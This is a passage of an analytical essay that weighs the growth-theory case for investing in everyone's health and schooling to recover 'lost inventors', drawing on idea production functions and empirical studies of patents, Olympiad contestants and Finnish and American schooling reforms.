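# Automated research and the case for investing in everyone

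## The argument and the growth theory behind it

Investing in everyone means public or private spending on the health, schooling and security of a whole population, rather than on a search for its most talented members. The instrumental case for it, one of several defences, is that such spending yields more invention, which benefits everyone. Nobody can tell at birth who will go on to find a vaccine or a better battery, so a society that lets many of its children grow up sick or unschooled loses inventions that would have helped everybody. Much of the argument's appeal is that a person can accept it without being generous.

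Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Progress depends on new ideas, and new ideas depend on research effort.
2. Many people who could invent never do. These are the lost inventors: people who could have made inventions but did not, because of where, when or to whom they were born.
3. Investing in everyone, and not only searching for the gifted, brings those people in.
4. Human inventors remain a scarce input to research.

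The conclusion is that even someone who cares about nothing except progress should invest in everyone.

### Who has made the argument

The English economist Alfred Marshall had already made most of this argument in *Principles of Economics*, a textbook first published in 1890. He held that giving the mass of the people more opportunities than most of them could use would be profitable "as a mere investment", because some who would otherwise have died unknown would get the start they needed. He thought one inventor of Henry Bessemer's rank could pay for the education of a whole town. By his reckoning, Bessemer's chief invention, a cheap way of making steel, added as much to England's productive power as the labour of a hundred thousand men.

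Marshall guessed that the highest natural abilities were somewhat rarer among working-class children than among the children of the better off. But manual workers and their families outnumbered everyone else four or five to one, so he thought it likely that more than half of the country's natural genius belonged to them, and that much of it went to waste. At four to one, the working class would have more than half of the talent as long as talent was more than a quarter as common among them as among everyone else.

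Modern advocates often make a stronger claim than they need. In an essay for the Progress Forum, a site about the causes of material progress, Akileswaran, Mason and Mazumdar repeat the saying that talent is equally distributed and opportunity is not. Readers objected in the comments that international test scores vary a great deal between countries. Those scores are weak evidence about differences in talent because they partly reflect schooling. Premise 2 requires only a good deal of talent among people who now get no chance to use it, so it could be true even if talent is not equally distributed.

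The essay mainly argues that continued progress takes more researchers, because each one seems to produce fewer new ideas than researchers once did. Some 6.6 billion people, 84% of humanity, live in low- and middle-income countries, which make little use of their talent. Scholarships and fellowships find gifted people one at a time, and the essay calls them "too narrow" on their own. Economic growth in poor countries would work on a larger scale, because more families could afford to send someone to a research centre abroad, and universities and firms at home could develop talent without anyone having to discover it first. China and India already contribute at the frontier, though their incomes per person in 2021 were a fifth and a thirtieth of America's. India's space agency sent a probe to Mars at its first attempt, on roughly a tenth of the budget of NASA's comparable mission.

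That is good evidence for premise 2 but weaker evidence for premise 3. The Mars probe may even count against premise 3, since India evidently found enough engineers without first making most Indians well off. One commenter argued that anyone who wants breakthroughs in string theory should look for young mathematical prodigies and help them, and that widespread schooling instead helps ordinary workers come up with many small ideas. This is the main dispute over premise 3, and the essay's examples do not settle it.

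The American economist Alex Tabarrok has made the argument at least twice. In a 2009 talk, *How ideas trump crises*, he said that "one apple feeds one man, but an idea can feed the world." Fewer than one person in a thousand was then a scientist or engineer. Tabarrok estimated that there would be more than five times as many if the whole world were as rich as the United States, and he wondered how many people as gifted as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan were working in the fields. His 2018 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Misallocation of International Math Talent*, discussed teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that rich countries put a larger share of their workers into science and engineering, which is one reason everyone gains when other countries grow rich. He added that the world loses most potentially great mathematicians from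 poorer countries long before they could enter any Olympiad.

The same year, the animation studio Kurzgesagt released *A Selfish Argument for Making the World a Better Place*, subtitled "Egoistic Altruism", a video made with the economist Max Roser and supported by the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. Boing Boing's *Egoistic Altruism* (2018) summarised the video's argument that innovation has a supply side and a demand side: education adds inventors, and wealth adds customers who can pay for what they invent. Tabarrok's talk also covers demand. He argues that if China and India were as rich as the United States, the market for cancer drugs would be eight times as large, and drug companies would have that much more reason to look for them. The four premises leave out demand, which depends on people having money, whether or not they have any talent, so the demand argument and the premises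 could hold or fail independently.

### Why an idea is not like a loaf

When one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can eat it. Economists call such goods rival, and nearly everything people buy is rival, including oil, computers and a surgeon's time. Ideas, such as a recipe for bread, are nonrival, because any number of people can use them at the same time without leaving less for others. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, put that fact at the centre of growth theory in a 1990 paper.

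Oral rehydration therapy is one of Romer's favourite examples of a nonrival idea, according to *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019). Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because their parents withheld fluids. Somebody worked out that water with a little sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals, in the right proportions, rehydrates a sick child. Unlike the sugar, the proportions are nonrival, so once known they could save any number of children every year.

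Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double a factory's output by building an identical one with as many workers and machines, without inventing the product again. If it also improves the ideas, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Average income depends on the number of computers per worker, since a new computer makes only one worker more productive, but on the total stock of ideas, since a new idea can make any number of workers more productive.

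Nonrivalry makes it possible for everyone to benefit from an idea but doesn't guarantee it. Patents and trade secrets can shut people out for a time. Romer's own model depends on them, because the profits from temporary exclusivity pay inventors to search for new ideas. In the instrumental case, whether an idea is one "from which all benefit" therefore depends partly on law and prices.

### The idea production function

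Premise 1 has a standard mathematical form, the idea production function: an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the research effort put in and the ideas already found. With a constant added, the version in Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, is:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

- R is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of ideas already found.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
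- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If it is 0.5, some of them find the same things, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow.
- φ (phi) captures what past discoveries do to present research. Above zero, old ideas help people to find new ones. Below zero, the easy finds have gone and each new one takes more work. Jones assumes that φ is less than 1.

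The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. Divide both sides by A, so that the left side becomes g, the proportional growth rate of ideas:

g = θ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

For g to hold steady, the top and the bottom of that fraction must grow at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn ÷ (1−φ)

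Jones considers a λ of 1 and a φ of −2 roughly right for the American economy as a whole. With those values, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1% a year.

Romer's original equation set φ at exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers would then produce steady growth forever, and a growing number would make growth accelerate. The data rule this out. Between the early 1970s and the 2010s, the density of transistors on computer chips grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. Jones and his co-authors found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and data on individual firms. A typical estimate across such cases is that research productivity falls by about 5% a year.

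More people means more progress for two reasons. First, more people can do more research, and sharing their findings among a larger population doesn't dilute them, so average income rises. Second, each proportional improvement is harder to get than the last, so the number of people searching has to keep rising just to keep growth steady. In a 1993 article, Michael Kremer compared this idea with the very long-run history of world population, and Jones judges that the prediction that larger populations lead to faster growth holds up very well over thousands of years. In Kremer's model, technology also limited how many people could live, so causation ran both ways.

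The formula poses a problem for the instrumental case, though, because long-run growth depends on n, the growth rate of the number of researchers, and not on R, the number itself. If bringing in the world's lost inventors doubled R, growth would jump, but researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner and growth would return to its old rate. Income would remain higher than it would otherwise have been. Better schooling for existing researchers would have the same effect, because it would raise their productivity only once.

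"Once" can take a long time. In Jones's model, with φ at −2, an economy that starts at 2% growth and is heading back to 1% needs about 14 years to get halfway. With φ at 0.8, his figure for computer chips, it needs about two centuries. One-off gains have also supplied most of the growth that Americans have known. Jones divides up the 2% or so by which income per person has risen each year since 1950, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation:

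| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 |

Of these sources of growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely. The others must eventually stop, because years of schooling are limited by lifespan and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. The world is far from the research limit, with fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two per thousand. Jones considers what would happen if the number of researchers grew as China, India and other countries develop. If it tripled, income per person would end up 1.44 times as high as otherwise, and if it grew sevenfold, 1.91 times as high.

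Those multiples are large, but much smaller than a sevenfold rise in researchers might suggest, and they depend on an exponent that nobody knows well. Jones raises the increase in researchers to the power of one third. Studies of migration into the United States and of resettlement in post-war West Germany have produced exponents between 0.7 and 1.3. At 0.9, tripling the number of researchers would multiply income by about 2.7. Jones suspects that these estimates are higher partly because activity moved from one region to another, which would cancel out for the world as a whole.

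Falling birth rates make the argument more urgent. Fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already too low to keep their populations from eventually shrinking. In Jones's model, if the number of researchers falls steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stagnate. He sees two broad grounds for hope: untapped talent and machines that do research.

These two hopes are hard to reconcile in the instrumental case. The equation doesn't require R to consist of people. Marshall didn't need to state premise 4, because in 1890 only people could do research. Research is partially automated when machines do some research tasks and others still need people. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers partially automated research long ago, and researchers remained scarce. Research is fully automated when machines can do every research task without human help. Premises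 1, 2 and 3 could then all be true and the conclusion could still fail, because someone who cared only about progress might do better to buy machines than to build schools.

### Reasons and motives

A baker might pay for her apprentice to see a dentist because toothache slows him down and she has orders to fill. That reason is instrumental, and it no longer applies if he quits. She might also pay because he is in pain, which is just as strong a reason after he quits. His pain is a non-instrumental ground, meaning a reason to protect a person's welfare that would hold even if that person contributed nothing to anyone else.

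Advocates of the instrumental case usually hold non-instrumental views as well. Marshall valued education as a means to wealth, but also thought that, "regarded as an end in itself", it was at least as worthy as any purpose wealth could serve. A blog post that recommended the Kurzgesagt video, and shared its title, *A Selfish Argument for Making the World a Better Place*, presented the economic argument as an addition to the ethical ones. The video itself is blunter, giving the example of a poor farmer whose work is of no use to the viewer, but whose children might go to university and develop things that are if he becomes better off. On that reasoning alone, the farmer has no claim to a better life once the viewer can get the inventions somewhere else.

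Because ideas are nonrival, investing in everyone may be justified even if people with power have little motive to do it. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only on the ideas of their own researchers; nearly every country eventually benefits from ideas found elsewhere. If a finance minister pays to educate a future inventor, the benefits will therefore go largely to foreigners, and the minister's country can enjoy foreign inventions without having paid for anyone's schooling. The spending may be a poor bargain for the treasury even if it is an excellent one for the world. The word "selfish" in the video's title hides this problem, since each viewer may well benefit when everybody prospers, but it is much less clear that any one viewer would gain by paying for it.

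Motive can also weaken for reasons unrelated to borders. Luke Drago, who co-wrote the essay *The Intelligence Curse*, told the Limitless Podcast that once AI can do most or all human labour, governments and companies may lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. He added that they would not necessarily stop caring. The incentive could disappear even if every non-instrumental reason for looking after those people still held.

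## How much inventive talent is lost

Marshall could only guess how much of England's ability went to waste, but economists can now measure some of the waste in America because patents list inventors' names and nearly everyone appears in the tax records. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) matched patent and tax records and found 1.2 million people who had applied for or received an American patent between 1996 and 2014.

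The study then followed 16.4 million Americans born between 1980 and 1984 whose parents could also be identified. About 35,000 of them had become inventors by their early thirties. Among children with parents in the top 1% by income, 8 in every 1,000 became inventors, ten times the rate for children from families below the median. Even among high-income families, the rate rose with income, and was 22% higher for families on about $420,000 a year than for those on $193,000. Families on $193,000 could presumably already afford books and a decent school, so money alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

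The differences by sex and race are also large. Women made up 18% of the inventors born in 1980, up from 7% of those born in 1940, and at that pace it would take another 118 years for women to make up half. Among children who attended New York City public schools, the number who became inventors was 3.3 per 1,000 for Asian children, 1.6 for white children, 0.5 for Black children and 0.2 for Hispanic children.

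Patents are a rough measure of invention. Many are trivial. The median inventor in the data had one application and one citation from a later patent. Bell and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only people whose patents ranked in the top 5% of their age group for citations, and the pattern by parents' income was much the same. That check doesn't cover inventions that nobody patents, such as a better way to run a hospital ward. If children from poorer families grow up to make more of those, the gap in invention is smaller than the gap in patents.

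The gaps would also not reflect lost talent if the children who never invented lacked the ability or wanted to do something else.

### What early maths scores can explain

To see how much ability might matter, Bell and colleagues used the maths tests that New York City gives in third grade, when children are eight or nine. Among the children in their sample, 1.93 of every 1,000 from the richest fifth of families became inventors, against 0.52 of every 1,000 from the rest. They sorted the children into twenty bands by score and worked out how often poorer children in each band became inventors. Then they reweighted the bands to estimate what the poorer children's overall rate would have been if they had scored as well overall as the richer ones. The rate rose from 0.52 to 0.96, which closes only 31% of the gap.

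Among children who scored in the top 5%, those from richer families were more than twice as likely to become inventors. High scores made much less difference to poorer children's chances. Bell and colleagues infer that there is little room to increase invention among low-income children who score below the top tenth. This supports premise 2 but may weaken premise 3, since a test might find many of the lost inventors.

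Third-grade maths scores explain even less of the other gaps, accounting for under 10% of the gap between Black and white children and 2.4% of the gap between girls and boys.

Maths scores explain more of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children as they get older, reaching 48% by eighth grade. Poorer children may start out nearly level and be held back by their surroundings. But later tests may also be better at measuring ability that was there all along, and Bell and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out. If the trend is projected back to birth, scores explain less than 6% of the gap, but that figure deserves little weight because it relies on a straight line through six school grades in a sample with only 452 inventors.

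The 31% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because inventors may come disproportionately from the very top of the distribution of ability, and two children in the top 5% can still differ greatly in maths. A maths test also doesn't measure whether a child would enjoy inventing. The figure could be too high because a child's home can affect her score during the eight years before she sits the test, so some of the 31% may be due to environment too.

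### Growing up near inventors

The stronger evidence concerns childhood exposure to inventors, through family or neighbourhood. Among the children of inventors, 18 in 1,000 became inventors themselves, compared with 2 in 1,000 children whose parents held no patents. Inherited talent could explain that difference just as well as exposure could.

To separate the two, Bell and colleagues looked at what the children invented. The American patent office sorts patents into 445 technology classes, some so narrow that synthetic and natural resins are separate. A girl might inherit a gift for engineering from her father, but she is unlikely to inherit a gift for amplifiers and not for antennas. If inventors' children became inventors mainly because of their genes, the children of amplifier inventors should patent almost as often in closely related classes as in amplifiers.

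Bell and colleagues measured how close two patent classes are by how often the same people patented in both. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in their father's class, while fewer than 1 in 5,000 patented in the next closest class.

The same drop appears outside the family. Bell and colleagues excluded the children of inventors and compared the rest with their fathers' co-workers and with adults in the areas where they grew up. In both cases, the association between their patenting and that of the adults was 85% weaker for closely related classes than for the same class. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in medical devices.

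Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area had done so, while the number of male inventors made no detectable difference to them. Boys were influenced mainly by male inventors. Bell and colleagues estimate that if girls had as much exposure to female inventors as boys have to male ones, the gender gap in invention would shrink by about half, though this estimate extrapolates well beyond their data.

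This pattern probably arises because children pick up particular know-how or useful contacts, or simply learn that such a job exists. Inherited differences and school quality are less likely explanations because their effects would have to be oddly specific. Good maths teaching, for example, should help with antennas as much as with amplifiers.

However, exposure might change what people invent without changing whether they invent. A boy who would have designed antennas in one town might design amplifiers in another, and no inventor would be lost. Premise 2 requires that exposure affect the number of inventors.

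To test whether where children grow up affects their chance of becoming inventors, Bell and colleagues studied children whose families had moved once between parts of the country. Those who arrived in an inventive area at five went on to invent more often than those who arrived at fifteen, as would be expected if place matters. Growing up in an area like Austin, at the 75th percentile for inventors per head, instead of one like New Orleans, at the 25th, raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 37%. On these figures, about three-quarters of the correlation between an area's patent rate and how often its children go on to invent is causal.

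The 37% increase applies to a very small chance, so it amounts to between four and five extra inventors for every 10,000 children who make the switch. The method also assumes that families who move when a child is young don't differ, in ways that affect inventing, from families who make the same move later. Chetty and the economist Nathaniel Hendren had tested that assumption for earnings by comparing siblings. For patents, the sibling comparisons gave similar estimates, but inventors are so rare that the results were not statistically significant. The match by technology is better evidence than the study of movers that exposure has some effect, but the study better supports the particular effect that premise 2 requires.

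### Four times as many inventors

Bell and colleagues calculate that America would have 4.04 times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from the poorer 80% of families invented as often as white men from the richest fifth. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they assume that every gap closes completely, including the part associated with maths scores at age eight and any part that comes from differences in what people want to do with their lives.

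Patents by women and poorer people are no more likely than anyone else's to be among the most cited. If obstacles kept out only the weaker candidates, those who got past them should be better than average. The obstacles therefore seem to stop strong and weak candidates alike, so the new inventors would not necessarily be worse than the existing ones. Bell and colleagues mention another possibility, that discrimination continues after people become inventors and holds down their work.

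Their fourfold figure refers to the number of inventors, but people often repeat it as a figure for innovation. Even Opportunity Insights, the research group behind the study, wrote in its summary, *Finding America's "Lost Einsteins"*, that the country's "innovation rate" would quadruple. In an interview on the group's website, *Why "lost Einsteins" are hurting our economy*, Chetty spoke of "four times as much innovation". Nesta, a British innovation foundation, repeated the claim.

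The idea production function shows why the difference matters. In the form used earlier, the growth rate of ideas is

g = θ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

Now multiply R, the number of inventors, by four and assume that the newcomers are as good as the rest. With λ at 1, growth quadruples at first and then falls back to its old rate. By then A^(1−φ), where A is the stock of ideas, must be four times as large as it would otherwise have been. If 1−φ is 3, then A³ is four times as large, and A itself is larger by a factor of

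4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59

So four times as many inventors eventually leave the stock of ideas, measured by what it adds to productivity, about 59% higher. If ideas had been growing at 1% a year and the extra inventors all appeared overnight, the path would look like this:

| Years after the increase | Growth of ideas, % a year | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 37% |
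| 50 | 1.2 | 49% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 57% |

In practice the gain would arrive more slowly, since the lost inventors of the next generation are still children.

The value of 3 for 1−φ is rounded. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) got 3.4 for the American economy between 1930 and 2015 by comparing how fast research productivity fell with how fast the economy's productivity grew. At 3.4, the long-run gain is 50%. Allowing for some duplication of effort barely changes the gain, because lowering λ to 0.75 also lowers the value of 1−φ implied by the same data, and the two changes nearly cancel.

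Individual technologies vary much more. Bloom and colleagues found values of 0.2 for computer chips and 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. Quadrupling the number of researchers would eventually raise corn yields by 21% and make chips about a thousand times as dense as they would otherwise have been. If chip density had been growing at its usual 35% a year, most of that lead would appear within about 50 years. The chip figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much the result depends on the exponent. The studies of migration and resettlement that Jones reviews would also give gains much larger than 59%.

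One adjustment, however, lowers the estimated gain. Americans use ideas from everywhere, so R should cover the whole world, but Bell and colleagues counted only American inventors. If Americans made up a quarter of the world's inventors (a round number for illustration), quadrupling their number would multiply the world total by 1.75 and raise the stock of ideas by about 20%.

Xavier Jaravel, one of Bell's co-authors, wrote in an article for the IMF (2025) that equal opportunities for everyone in the top 1% of skill, whatever their family background, could increase GDP growth rates by 55%. Unlike the 59% above, this is a gain in the growth rate, not the level. An economy growing at 2% a year would speed up to 3.1%. If the faster growth lasted, income would be 59% ahead of its old path after 43 years and nearly three times as high after a century. A 55% boost lasting a decade or two is consistent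 with the worked example. A permanent boost would last only if research did not get harder as ideas accumulate, but Bloom and colleagues found that it does get harder almost everywhere they looked.

An estimate for women alone falls in between. Brouillette (2025), in *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth*, puts women's share of American inventors at 3% in 1976 and 14% in 2023. In earlier work that Jones cites, Brouillette estimated that removing the barriers to women could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century, which would leave income about 35% higher by the end. If as many women as men became inventors, there would be about 1.7 times as many inventors in total, which would raise income by only 20% under the cube-root rule. Brouillette's model allows for differences in talent, so part of the gap between the two figures may come from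 women displacing less able men.

### Olympiad contestants from poorer countries

These findings all concern people who grew up in one of the world's richest countries. The larger losses may be elsewhere, but comparing talent across countries is difficult because their schools and tests differ. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) avoided this problem by studying contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from about a hundred countries attempt the same six problems. They followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

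Each extra point a contestant scored, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations later on. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes, though that comparison is based on a handful of people.

Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from different countries who had earned the same score as teenagers. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They also produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56% because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages, an approximation that is accurate only when the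 differences are small.

These gaps don't necessarily mean that poor countries waste their mathematicians. Contestants there may train harder for the Olympiad, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they may enter mainly to win a university place and have no wish to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule consider both explanations and point out that rich countries probably have better training camps, which would bias the comparison the other way. They don't claim to know the cause, but weak universities at home and better pay outside mathematics are both plausible.

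The total loss in the data is also modest. If contestants from all the poorer countries had matched those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more publications and 17% more citations. Low-income countries supplied only 11% of the contestants, and the shortfall was smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

Agarwal and Gaule have good reason to regard their estimates as a lower bound. Anyone who reaches an Olympiad has already had a teacher who noticed their talent and comes from a country that sent a team. Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent one. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. The share of contestants exaggerates the imbalance, because each country can send at most six people, so Luxembourg can send as many as India. Still, the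 study can't count the children Tabarrok worried about, who drop out of sight long before any competition.

### Better jobs without new ideas

Sandra Day O'Connor, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952. The only job she could get was as a legal secretary. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019), Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues set out to measure how much the country lost by wasting such talent. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010.

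They assumed that the talents of women and Black men, relative to those of white men, had not changed in those fifty years. They used people's jobs and earnings to infer how high the barriers to each occupation had been. Then they calculated how the economy would have grown if the barriers had stayed at their 1960 level. Depending on the version of the model, better use of talent explains 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person.

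In the model behind that figure, technology improves at the same pace whoever does which job, so the figure doesn't measure the loss of inventors. Output rises because a woman who would have typed contracts now drafts them, or because a woman who would have worked unpaid at home now works for pay. The version of the model that explains 41.5% of growth in output per person explains 24% of growth in output per worker. The result also depends partly on how people choose jobs. If they choose entirely by taste and are equally able in every occupation, the share falls to about a fifth of growth in output per person.

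Hsieh and colleagues therefore provide only indirect support for premise 2. They show that barriers can keep very large numbers of able people out of skilled work, and research is probably no exception. They also find that falling barriers to education and training accounted for 36% of growth per person, compared with 8% for falling discrimination at work. But the instrumental case rests on ideas, which any number of people can use at once, whereas an hour of a lawyer's time spent on one client can't be spent on another. Jones, who drew on this study to estimate how much growth came from better use of people and resources, also counted that growth separately from growth due to new ideas.

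### What the lost inventors do instead

People who don't become inventors still use their talent in other work. Bell and colleagues note that quadrupling the number of inventors wouldn't necessarily raise welfare, because the people concerned may already have "other careers that also have substantial social returns". An excellent surgeon who might have designed medical devices is a lost inventor, but her patients benefit from her work.

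Agarwal and Gaule searched online for Olympiad medallists and found that those from poorer countries were less likely to work in university mathematics departments. They were no more likely to work in other academic fields or to have a visible job in industry, so they don't seem to have gone into a different kind of research instead. They may still be doing valuable work that doesn't show up online. Agarwal and Gaule think it more likely that the medallists' talent is poorly used, since anyone that good at mathematics probably has a much greater advantage in it than in other work.

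Even then, some new mathematicians would displace others, because universities have a limited number of posts. When talented Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991, they crowded out some American ones. Agarwal and Gaule cite that episode and argue that knowledge still advances faster if the most able people get the posts. They are probably right, but counting newcomers without subtracting the people they displace overstates the gain, unless research jobs grow with the number of people who could fill them.

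The argument about a rare natural advantage is convincing for a gold medallist but much weaker for the typical patent holder, who has one patent with one citation and might do more good as a teacher. Since a few inventions account for so much of the value, most of the gain from recovering lost inventors would come from a small number of them, while society would lose whatever all the others would have done instead.

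## Whether finding that talent requires investing in everyone

Premise 3 is that a search for the gifted would miss too many of the lost inventors, and that investing in everyone would reach them. This is a response to the objection that, if a few inventors account for most of the value of invention, a society might do better to look for them than to educate everybody.

Most real policies fall between a talent search and universal provision, which spends something on every child. A new university, for example, makes it easier for anyone nearby to get a degree, but only a small part of each generation will get one. Advocates of universal provision often rely on evidence from policies like that, but someone who favors talent searches could support those policies too.

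The ideal test would have one region spend a sum on schools and clinics for all its children and another spend the same sum on finding and training prodigies, then compare the number of inventions from each forty years later. Economists have had to rely on natural experiments from history instead.

### Making children stay at school

Compulsory schooling comes closest to a pure test of premise 3, because the state doesn't choose anyone for their promise. Only Massachusetts, Vermont and the District of Columbia had such a law in 1870, but every American state had one by 1920. In *Compulsory Innovation*, Davison, Doran and Yoon (2023) matched names in the 1940 census to names on patents for 6.7 million men born between 1885 and 1912, about 83,000 of whom had patented something. The law had required between zero and ten years of schooling, depending on a man's state and year of birth.

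Laws that required five or fewer years of school made no difference, presumably because most boys stayed that long anyway. Laws that required nine or more raised the average man's schooling by about 2%, or a sixth of a year, and raised patents by about 12%. Breakthrough patents, which Davison and colleagues define as those that differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones, rose by at least as much, though that estimate is less certain.

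An average increase of a sixth of a year could have such an effect because it combines many boys who would have stayed at school regardless with some who stayed much longer because of the law. Davison and colleagues estimate that each extra year of school caused by the laws raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by 31% to 45%, from a base of about 12 in 1,000. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error around the 31% runs from about 1% to 61%.

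States with strict laws may also have been improving in other ways, for example by hiring better teachers. Davison and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing men of the same age from the same part of the country. They also point out that if rising attendance had caused the laws, even lax laws should have been associated with more schooling, and they weren't. This is some evidence that attendance didn't cause the laws, but it doesn't rule out that states tightened their laws and improved their schools at the same time.

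The effect was larger in places with fewer inventors. For men who turned 18 in 1910, an extra year of school raised the chance of inventing by 0.56 percentage points in Alabama and 0.38 in California. School therefore seems to make up for some of the missing childhood exposure to inventors, which Bell and colleagues found so important. This supports premise 3, because a talent scout with a limited budget would probably have gone to California.

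*Does Compulsory Schooling Affect Innovation?*, a working paper from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that patents per head fell after states adopted compulsory schooling, starting around the time the first affected children reached ages 36 to 55. One suggested reason is that regimented schools discourage original thinking.

Davison and colleagues' result is easier to believe because they follow each man from his state of birth wherever he later lived, whereas a state's patents per head also change when inventors move in or out. The date of a state's first law is also a poor measure of how much schooling its children got, because several years often passed before the law required enough schooling to keep anyone in the classroom. Still, the two studies of the same reform differ on the sign of its effect, which is a reason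 not to rest premise 3 on either alone.

The men in Davison and colleagues' data had about 0.04 patents each. If the paper is right that a sixth of a year of school raised that by 12%, one extra patent takes about 35 extra years of schooling in total. Their estimates for a single extra year imply more like 60 to 80 years per patent. A year of school for a thirteen-year-old costs little compared with most research spending, but the typical patent isn't worth much either. Someone who cared only about progress could reasonably ask whether the money would do more if spent on people more likely to invent.

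### Universities within reach

Finland took a more targeted approach by expanding engineering education. In 1945, only universities in Helsinki and Turku, both in the south, taught engineering. Courses opened at Oulu in the north in 1959, at Tampere in 1965 and at Lappeenranta in the east in 1969. In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2011) used these openings to study whether engineering degrees turn people into inventors or merely attract people who would have invented anyway.

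They used an instrument, which is something that changes how much education people get but does not otherwise affect whether they invent. Their instrument was the distance from a person's birthplace to the nearest technical university in the year that person turned 18. A birthplace 100 kilometres closer raised the chance of getting an engineering degree by about a tenth. If people born closer also patented more, and distance affected patenting only through education, the degree must be the reason.

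In the province around Oulu, the share of local 18-year-olds who went on to become engineers rose from 0.7% in the nine years before the university opened to 2.2% in the nine years after. The share who became inventors rose from 0.04% to 0.19%, or about one extra inventor for every ten extra engineers. Around Helsinki, which had a technical university throughout, the number of engineers also grew, but there was only about one extra inventor for every 24 extra engineers.

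Nationwide, each engineer whom the new universities brought in produced between 0.2 and 0.3 American patents from 1988 to 1996, at least twice the figure from simply comparing engineers with everyone else. Toivanen and Väänänen infer that the newcomers were unusually inventive people who would otherwise have been unlikely to study engineering. They later wrote in *Does education lead to more innovation?* (2013) that these inventors "are not your 'run-of-the-mill' engineers". If so, a search that waited for keen applicants to come forward in Helsinki would have missed them.

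By the paper's estimate, Finns would have obtained about 20% fewer American patents without the three new universities. Other versions of the calculation put the loss as low as 13%. The abstract describes the 20% figure as an increase, but if patents would have been 20% lower without the universities, the universities increased them by 25%.

The method would overstate the effect if technical universities tend to be in places where industry is already inventive, which Toivanen and Väänänen think is very likely. The openings reduce this problem because they changed people's distance from a university without changing where anyone was born. The data also cannot show what the new engineers would have done instead. Toivanen and Väänänen accept that some of them might have added more to the economy in another career, and they do not claim that the result would hold outside post-war Finland.

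At five years for a degree, 0.2 to 0.3 patents per engineer works out to 17 to 25 years of university study for each extra patent. In Davison and colleagues' work on America, the equivalent was 35 to 80 years of ordinary schooling. I am not sure the gap is large enough to rely on, because a year of university costs more than a year of school and the Finnish count leaves out patents from before 1988 or after 1996.

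 The comparison is rough, but it gives no support to the idea that the broadest spending yields the most inventions for the money.

The universities also affected the next generation. Finland has fairly equal incomes and free education, yet children of its richest parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of its poorest, much as in the United States. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) found that most of this link with income disappeared once they took the parents' education into account.

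Aghion and colleagues then used the distance method on parents, in data on 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981. When a mother or father got a master's degree because a university was close by, their child's chance of becoming an inventor rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.67%. These parents were probably more able than most, and the estimate for a child picked at random is lower, about 1.5 points, which is still more than double the average.

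Inherited ability doesn't seem to fully explain this. When Aghion and colleagues compared men with similar scores on the Finnish army's intelligence test for conscripts, the estimated effect of a parent's degree shrank by between a fifth and a little over a third.

A search for gifted children can't produce gains of this kind, because the parents have usually finished their own education by the time the search starts. So there is an instrumental reason to educate people who will never invent anything themselves. But it is a reason to educate them well beyond the basics, and only 6% of the people in the data had a parent with a master's degree.

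### When Finland stopped sorting children at eleven

A Finnish reform that ended early selection in schools bears more directly on premise 3. Until the 1970s, Finland split children into academic and vocational tracks at age 11. Between 1972 and 1977, starting in the north, it moved to comprehensive schools that kept all children together until 16.

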